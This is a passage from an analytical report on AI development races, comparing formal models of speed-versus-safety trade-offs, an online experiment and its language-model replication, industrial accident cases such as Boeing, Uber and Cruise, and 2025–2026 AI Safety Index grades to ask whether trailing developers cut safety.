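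Suppose the leader takes the better of two paths, which succeeds 60% of the time, and a follower takes the other, which succeeds 50% of the time. The follower succeeds while the leader fails 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, which narrows the gap. The leader succeeds while the follower fails 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, which widens it. The follower gains a chance of catching up but falls further behind on average.

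Cabral's result requires the two paths to be almost equally promising. If one is much better, both firms take it. The leader also wants to take whichever path the follower chooses, as the leading boat in a two-boat race shadows the one behind. A large AI developer may be able to do something similar by funding a small team in each promising direction. Cabral suspects that the best strategy becomes much more complicated with more than two competitors, as in AI.

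*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) gives another reason to try something unusual. In its model, the standard technology becomes more expensive for a follower the further behind it is, while the cost of a "crazy" technology that is less likely to succeed stays the same. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy technology. In AI, this applies best to a laboratory that wants to overtake the leader, since one that only wants to catch up can copy the leader.

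A laboratory of this kind is the clearest example here of a high-variance bet, since it may end up with a breakthrough or with nothing to sell. But its founders may believe that their direction is better on average. If so, they would choose it even if they were ahead, so being behind would not explain the decision. An investor who backs several such laboratories also takes less risk than the people who work at one.

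### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". His memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) reported that the company would work on personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability. It would delay advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse, though SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Altman did not plan to scrap these projects.

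OpenAI put more effort into one product by taking staff and resources from others. Making a chatbot faster and more reliable is fairly predictable work, and OpenAI could restart the delayed projects later. The company also didn't think it needed to take a big risk. Altman told staff that a reasoning model due the following week was already outperforming Gemini, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

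The decision looks more like threat rigidity. OpenAI's leaders ordered people off newer projects and back to ChatGPT, the product that had made the company successful. But that was also a reasonable response to a competitor that was winning over ChatGPT's users, so the resemblance does not prove that OpenAI was acting out of habit.

However, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's rapid growth had led it to neglect programmers and business customers, according to *OpenAI 的中场战事* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese summary of Heath's August 2026 report for TIME, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Anthropic had won many of these customers with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI. Altman admitted that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in both product direction and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

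OpenAI had by then made a larger change than the code red. It cut back its Sora video generator and Atlas web browser and moved staff and computing power to its coding agent, Codex. This too was mainly a reallocation, towards a market that Anthropic had already shown to be profitable. The move made OpenAI more dependent on one product, which added some risk, but far less than betting on an untested technology would have.

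By December 2026 OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets. It had postponed its stock market listing to 2027, and executives told staff to treat revenue growth as their "North Star", according to Yildirim's *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (2026). On March and Shapira's account, a company in this position will take more risks to reach its target, unless its managers are worried about survival. But telling staff to put revenue first may make its research more cautious, because it favours products that can sell soon over projects that will probably fail.

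## Models of cutting safety to catch up

A company that skips safety work to save time can endanger its rivals and the public as well as itself. Because it keeps the gains from finishing sooner but bears only part of the harm, it may accept more danger than it would if it bore all the harm.

Researchers who model this problem assume a trade-off between speed and safety, because staff, computing power and time spent on testing and safeguards cannot also go towards making a model more capable. The trade-off applies to precautions that delay a release or make the product less useful, but not to all safety work. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, so even a trailing developer has commercial reasons to work on reliability.

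*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three influences on a company's decision to race: how heavily it discounts future income, how much of the danger falls on others, and what it gains by beating its rivals. The models below differ mainly in how they treat the last two.

### How the size of the lead affects the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that the AI works safely. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every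 team. For example, if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's victory and a disaster as equally bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

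Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 1.2, the follower's is 1.0, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took full precautions, its score would be 0.2. The follower could beat that with a safety level just below 0.8 and get a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with only 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking.

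In general, a follower can overtake a leader with safety level s and a lead of Δ by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ, and accepting defeat gives it (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the level the leader chooses. In the example it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The disaster risk is 1 − Δ/e when the lead is smaller than enmity, and zero otherwise:

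| Lead (Δ) | Risk at enmity 0.25 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this version, the follower always loses, so its own precautions never matter directly. It creates danger only when it is close enough to threaten the leader, who then cuts safety to stay ahead.

More teams make a narrow lead more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. At enmity 0.5, the figures are 42% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, share technology and build trust.

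Another way to lower enmity is a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to the model. If firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 effectively falls to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the disaster risk then drops from 75% to 60%. But the promise would have to be credible, and a company that had just won the race might be powerful enough to break it.

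These percentages show how risk changes with the lead, but they are not forecasts, because a lead does not correspond to a fixed amount of time. The same is true of the steps in a patent race.

### When the follower deploys an unsafe system

The follower can also create danger directly if it deploys a system before it knows how to make it safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied this problem for states competing over a technology such as military AI. A state can deploy early to gain an advantage over its rival, or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks. An accident would harm both sides.

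In one model, a follower waits if it is not very capable or if the two sides are only moderately hostile, and it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If the sides are very hostile and the follower is closer to the leader's level, it gambles on cutting corners to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

A simplified calculation using the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues shows why both capability and enmity matter. It assumes that the leader will win safely if the follower waits. If the follower deploys now, it has a chance p of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader still wins. For the follower, winning is worth e more than losing, and a disaster is worth 1 − e less than losing. The follower should therefore deploy if p × e is greater than d × (1 − e).

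If deploying carries a 10% chance of disaster, a capable follower with a 30% chance of winning should deploy when enmity is above 0.25. A weak follower with a 5% chance should deploy only when enmity is above 0.67. At an enmity of 0.5, only the capable follower should deploy, and at 0.2 neither should. Weightlifters showed a similar pattern, taking the most risk when they were behind but still within reach of a higher place.

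Catching up can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If the capable follower learned enough to keep its 30% chance of winning with only a 1% chance of disaster, it would still deploy at an enmity of 0.5, but the risk would fall from 10% to 1%. If the weak follower caught up to the same position, it would start to deploy, and the risk would rise from zero to 1%.

Safety research can backfire for a related reason. At an enmity of 0.5, a follower with a 30% chance of winning should wait if the chance of disaster is 40%. If researchers reduced that chance to 20%, deployment would become worthwhile, and the actual risk would rise from zero to 20%. This is risk compensation, in which people use a technology less cautiously because it is safer. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors are not yet deploying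 them. The effect does not arise if competitors would deploy the technology anyway.

The gamble makes sense only if early deployment could win something valuable. A commercial developer that rushes out an inferior model usually gains little, because customers can buy the leader's. Most trailing AI companies are therefore closer to the weak follower in this calculation, unless they expect one breakthrough to decide the race.

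### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance and on a number m, called decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2m)), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. Its chance is 55% when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10.

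Risk usually rises with decisiveness. When luck dominates, a follower gains little by cutting safety, and the leader has little to fear from a follower that does. When a small difference in performance settles the race, both have a strong reason to cut safety. When the better performer always wins, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues, and the follower's safety level is (1 − enmity) times the leader's. In the earlier example with a leader at 0.4, the follower would choose 0.2, and at an enmity of 1 it would take no precautions.

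Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. States that know only their own capability take fewer precautions the less capable they are, because they expect to be behind. When states know everyone's capability, their precautions depend on the gap between them. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut safety, but two states that learn they are close may both cut it drastically.

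Making capabilities public can therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues' results for two teams show. At an enmity of 1, with capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. At an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. In both cases, the risk is zero if neither team knows either capability.

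Public information looks safer when luck plays a larger part, which corresponds to a lower m. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6. When m is about 6, a competitor with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

The paper illustrates the argument with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by quickly building more missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the opposite case, the 1957 launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite within four months.

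These cases fit the model's account of how beliefs affect effort, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because building missiles faster doesn't necessarily mean building them less carefully. The researchers also chose the cases to illustrate the model rather than to test it.

In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser can too, a change that matters more for trailing AI developers. The danger is greater in these races, partly because the loser is usually less capable and less careful. Each state also takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less when its rival can cause a disaster. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each state chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

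In this version, the most reckless competitors can be the moderately capable states rather than the least capable. This can happen when enmity is below its maximum and states know only their own capability. A weak state may then become more careful, because it is likely to lose and its own system could still cause a disaster, which it considers worse than a rival's victory.

### More firms and less safety

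*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of competitors rather than the gap between them. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. The first firm to succeed gains a large prize, but a catastrophe harms every firm.

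If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda argues that it can be rational for a firm to pursue something it expects to be harmful, because the firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

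In an example with invented numbers, a firm would gain 50 by winning the race and lose 100 in a catastrophe. If it stays out of the race, its rivals have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the risk rises to 32%, but the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected result is then 0.68 × 0.25 × 50 − 0.32 × 100 = −23.5. The firm expects to lose less by racing, but racing makes a catastrophe slightly more likely for everyone else.

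Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. More resources can reduce the danger when there are few firms, because each has enough for both speed and safety, but they increase it when the number of firms is above the critical number. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe, even though it would slow development.

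Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that some commitments to slow down can benefit all firms. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety, they have less reason to hurry. This may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race, since under a common rule they need not fear that rivals will exploit their caution.

The results concern the number of competing firms rather than which of them is behind. They are still relevant to trailing developers, because each one that stays in the race adds to the number of competitors. In this model, a merger or withdrawal should make the remaining firms safer, provided they do not spend the freed resources on speed.

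### When the leader pauses and the follower races

The models described so far give competitors little chance to respond to each other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than a firm developing at full speed, and sets the capability threshold below which AI is safe. If the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows or stays the same as the AI moves further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

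The model has two main equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour where neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, when the firms are level and near the safety threshold, they deliberately limit the growth of AI capability to a speed that safety work can match.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leading firm may pause or slow down until its rival catches up. The follower always develops at full speed. This adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the most capable AI, which belongs to the leader. The follower's profit rises with its own capability, and development has no direct cost. Fudenberg and Koh add that if the follower slowed down, the leader would have less reason to wait for it.

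The leader gives up part of its advantage to avoid a disaster that would end its profits, but only if safety research is not too far behind. If safety research has a long way to go, a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to danger for a long time, so it keeps racing.

For example, suppose that racing makes a firm's profit grow at a rate of 2, that a racing rival reduces this growth by 1, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at 0.5 and there is no danger. If the rate of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold, keeping pace is better for both firms when that rate is above 0.5.

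But if its rival races regardless, a firm that slows to half speed lowers its growth rate by 1, so it benefits only if the disaster rate is above 1. The firms therefore race if the disaster rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, unconditional racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

The follower's future behaviour is therefore crucial in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Both would have gained if the rival had agreed to keep pace with safety research. A trailing developer can thus undermine the leader's restraint while it is still behind and has done nothing dangerous, if the leader expects it to keep racing after it catches up.

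Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. In another version of the model, each firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pacing builds a lead before the rival can respond. If safety research moves at half speed, the lead equals half the delay. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot remove the lead.

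With the discount rate of 3 and disaster rate of 0.9 used above, pacing can last if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, pacing fails however short the delay, and if it is 1 or more, pacing can last however long the delay.

AI developers keep their strongest models private for a time, so this version is more realistic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside companies and reporting on internal progress. This helps only in the middle range of risk. If the companies believe the danger is small, they will race even if they can see everything their rivals do.

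The model has only two firms, which makes restraint look easier than it may be in AI. A leader that pauses for one rival may have several others catching up, and each of them would have to pause too. The model also assumes that more advanced AI does not speed up safety research. If it did, the leader would give up more by pausing.

### Where the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues find that a narrower gap is never safer when capabilities are public, while Stafford and colleagues find that it can be if the follower is capable and hostile. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the first model, the follower's AI has no effect, so all the danger comes from a leader under pressure. In the second, a follower can deploy a technology it does not yet understand, and may learn to use it more safely as it makes further progress.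 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that lagging participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which fits the second model better.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a follower is harmless until it catches up. This assumption is reasonable for disasters that only the most advanced system could cause, such as an escape from human control. It is less convincing for misuse, since an attacker may get more help from a weaker model without safeguards than from a stronger one that refuses. For misuse, the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which the loser's precautions also matter is more realistic.

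Models also differ on whether greater danger makes competitors more careful. Greater danger favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a catastrophe does not deter racing, because the loss is the same for everyone and so cancels out when a competitor decides when to deploy. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, the effect depends on whether stopping development removes the danger. If it does, a higher risk shortens the race. If existing systems remain dangerous, only growth in the risk restrains the firms, and a uniformly higher risk makes them race for longer because they have less future income to protect.

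The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a competitor can make itself safer by slowing down. In the pacing equilibrium it can, because safety research catches up and the rival also holds back. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that withdraws is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so fear of a catastrophe gives it little reason to withdraw. A trailing AI developer is usually in a similar position to that firm, since its restraint does not slow the leader.

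Most of these models also leave out the cost of staying in the race. If they included realistic costs, some of the followers that cut corners or race at full speed would give up instead.

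## How people and companies behind in a race have treated safety

The formal models make conflicting predictions about whether a competitor that falls behind becomes more reckless. Experiments, accident investigations and comparisons of AI developers offer some evidence. In experiments, researchers control the incentives, but the participants have little to lose. Accident investigators examine real decisions in detail, but only at companies that had accidents. Comparisons of AI developers cover the right industry, but there are few developers to compare, and they differ in much more than their position in the race.

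### An experiment with a safe and an unsafe option

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

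Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than safe development, whatever the rival did. The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

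The rules imply the following expected points for a player who makes the same choice in every round, against a rival who also never changes:

| Maximum risk | Safe player, safe rival | Unsafe player, safe rival | Safe player, unsafe rival | Unsafe player, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development has the higher payoff whether the rival develops safely or unsafely. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival's choice has the higher payoff.

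Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected players to choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the group with a 10% maximum risk after participants did not behave as their original model predicted. Players in that group seem to have chosen unsafe development more often than the others, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

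The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers chose after seeing the results, of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one of their two fullest statistical models, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. The coefficient was −0.296 per step (p = 0.048), just within the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In the other model, which leaves out the player's first choice of the race, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

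The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. Suppose a player who is level with the rival chooses unsafe development half the time. The coefficients of the first model imply these chances for the same player when one step behind:

| Choices in the previous round | Chance of an unsafe choice when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% |
| Only the rival unsafe | 52% |
| Only the player unsafe | 46% |
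| Both unsafe | 45% |

After choosing unsafe development, players who were behind were less likely to choose it again than players who were level. In a simpler model that ignores how position combines with earlier moves, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, though chance could explain the difference.

The game's design may hide a real effect of falling behind. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so habitual risk-takers tend to lead. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

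The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the player's position in the race did. In the same full model, a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time did so about 65% of the time if the rival had just made an unsafe move. This fits the payoffs, since matching the rival is the better choice at the two higher levels of risk. But the rival's last move and the player's position both narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to test attitudes to risk, which also adjusts for differences between pairs.

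A setback in the game hurts only the player who caused it, and only if that player wins or ties, so a follower who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing unsafe development. The experiment therefore tests how people gamble rather than whether they will endanger others, which is the main concern with AI. It is at most weak support for Stafford and colleagues' view that followers cut corners.

### Language models in the same game

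In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven language models on the same game and on versions with three to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for its answers, could change its choices even though the rules stayed the same.

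Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted differently to being behind. In the larger races, the link between rank and unsafe play varied with the model and its assigned personality. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave, but a good reason to distrust simulations that use language models as stand-ins for AI developers.

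### Boeing, Uber and Cruise

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a company taking safety risks while trying to catch up with a rival. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, a longstanding Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and that summer Boeing committed to putting new engines on the existing 737, because a new aircraft would have taken years longer.

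The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US House transportation committee concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. This gave the company a reason to play down MCAS to regulators and pilots.

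Being behind probably contributed, because the A320neo determined both Boeing's timetable and its decision to modify an old design. But Boeing was behind on only one product, and not by much. The MAX entered service about 16 months after the A320neo, and Boeing delivered more aircraft in total than Airbus every year from 2012 to 2018. The case is therefore a better fit for models in which close competitors cut safety than for models of a desperate follower. The committee also blamed weak oversight by the US aviation regulator, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

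Uber was far behind its main rival when one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 accident report that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's setup disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The company had also cut the human operators in each car from two to one.

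The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at a phone. It listed several failures by Uber as contributing factors, including poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture.

Shortly after the crash, Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (The New York Times) that Uber was having trouble meeting its target of 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported that its cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. Different roads and methods of counting make the figures hard to compare, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that Waymo was ahead. Uber still hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of the year.

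The NTSB did not attribute Uber's decisions to competition, although they look like those of a company cutting corners because it was behind. Uber also had a history of defying regulators that predated its troubles with self-driving cars. In December 2016 it tested the cars in San Francisco without the required permit until California revoked their registrations. A company with that culture might have taken the same risks even if it had been ahead.

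The case of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, is weaker evidence. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and in 2024 the company admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

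Cruise competed with Waymo but was not clearly behind in deployment. In August 2023 it had about 300 cars on San Francisco's streets at night when the state, after a series of incidents, asked it to halve its fleet. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response to the accident, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. If competition played a part, it was probably through pressure to expand quickly, which a company in the lead can feel too.

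Both accidents badly damaged the companies responsible. Uber suspended its tests for months and sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Many of the formal models treat a disaster as equally bad for every competitor, but these accidents hurt Waymo far less. A trailing company therefore has a selfish reason to be careful if an accident could probably be traced to it. That reason is weaker if the company expects to fail anyway.

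### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower operating margins tended to have higher accident rates, most clearly among the smaller carriers. The study included airlines whether or not they had accidents. Accident investigations leave out companies that were careful or lucky, so they cannot show how often trailing companies behave recklessly.

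Rose measured airlines' profits rather than their position in a race, and a large airline can lose money while a small one does well. The study therefore suggests that companies neglect safety because they are short of money, rather than because they are behind. In AI, the two explanations apply to different companies. Meta has trailed on capability but has a very profitable advertising business, while OpenAI was at or near the frontier in December 2026 but was missing its revenue targets.

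Airlines also have to meet detailed safety rules, which limit how much even a struggling airline can save on safety. AI developers face fewer rules, so financial pressure could affect their safety work more.

### How AI developers score on safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, publishes safety grades for AI developers about twice a year. It also helped fund the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and harm already done, and the institute averaged their grades. On its scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table compares the results with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and shows which companies answered the institute's questionnaire each time.

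| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No |
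| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

Meta scored 1.32, a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got Fs. These results seem to support the idea that trailing developers neglect safety. The top three companies on safety also took turns leading on capability in 2026, and Mistral, which was far behind them, came last.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth also fits this pattern, because it happened while the company was catching up. Reviewers credited Meta with testing its models more and describing more fully how they might cause harm.

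But the fall of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, is harder to explain by capability rank. Artificial Analysis ranked SpaceX fourth in early September 2026, ahead of Z.ai and Google, yet xAI had scored below both on safety in July. Reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. They also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images on a large scale, including images of minors.

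The leaders' scores are also low in absolute terms. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for their plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

### Other explanations for the scores

Disclosure explains part of the pattern. The companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places in both editions. Meta rose when it began answering, and xAI fell when it stopped. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and it counts participation in the survey as one of its indicators. But DeepSeek answered neither time and its score fell even more than xAI's, so disclosure cannot explain everything. Small differences in score mean little because the institute changed some reviewers and added two indicators between the editions.

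The grades for different areas are more informative. For risk assessment, where companies earn credit mainly by documenting their tests, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ and Z.ai and Alibaba got an F. The gap between leaders and followers is much smaller for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and known incidents and depends less on what companies publish about themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C in that area, and the two Chinese companies got a C−. Meta got only a D−, despite its fuller documentation.

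A company's country also matters. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities would lead a developer to add safeguards or stop. The institute says the companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. But these results don't show that Chinese companies are uniquely careless, because one American and one European company failed alongside DeepSeek.

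In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index's method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair for tests of a model's built-in safeguards. But a company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework, and Z.ai, which also releases open-weight models, scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Axios also noted that several members of the panel share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, which may make them harder on companies that dismiss those concerns.

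Lack of money alone is a poor explanation for limited safety testing at companies behind the frontier. Alibaba and xAI had the resources to do much more, although a small company such as Mistral may struggle to pay for extensive testing.

A developer's culture may matter more than its position in the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a safety framework, when its best model, Claude 2, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In this case, a trailing developer did more on safety than the leader, which suggests that Anthropic's high score in 2026 owes more to its founders' priorities than to its place at the frontier.

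Nine companies are too few to separate these influences statistically. Being behind may make some difference, but the grades alone are not strong evidence for it.

### Tests of the models

Tests by outsiders avoid some of the problems with disclosure because they measure how models behave. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores on a set of Stanford University safety tests, out of a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.97. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both scored 0.91, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.87, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.84.

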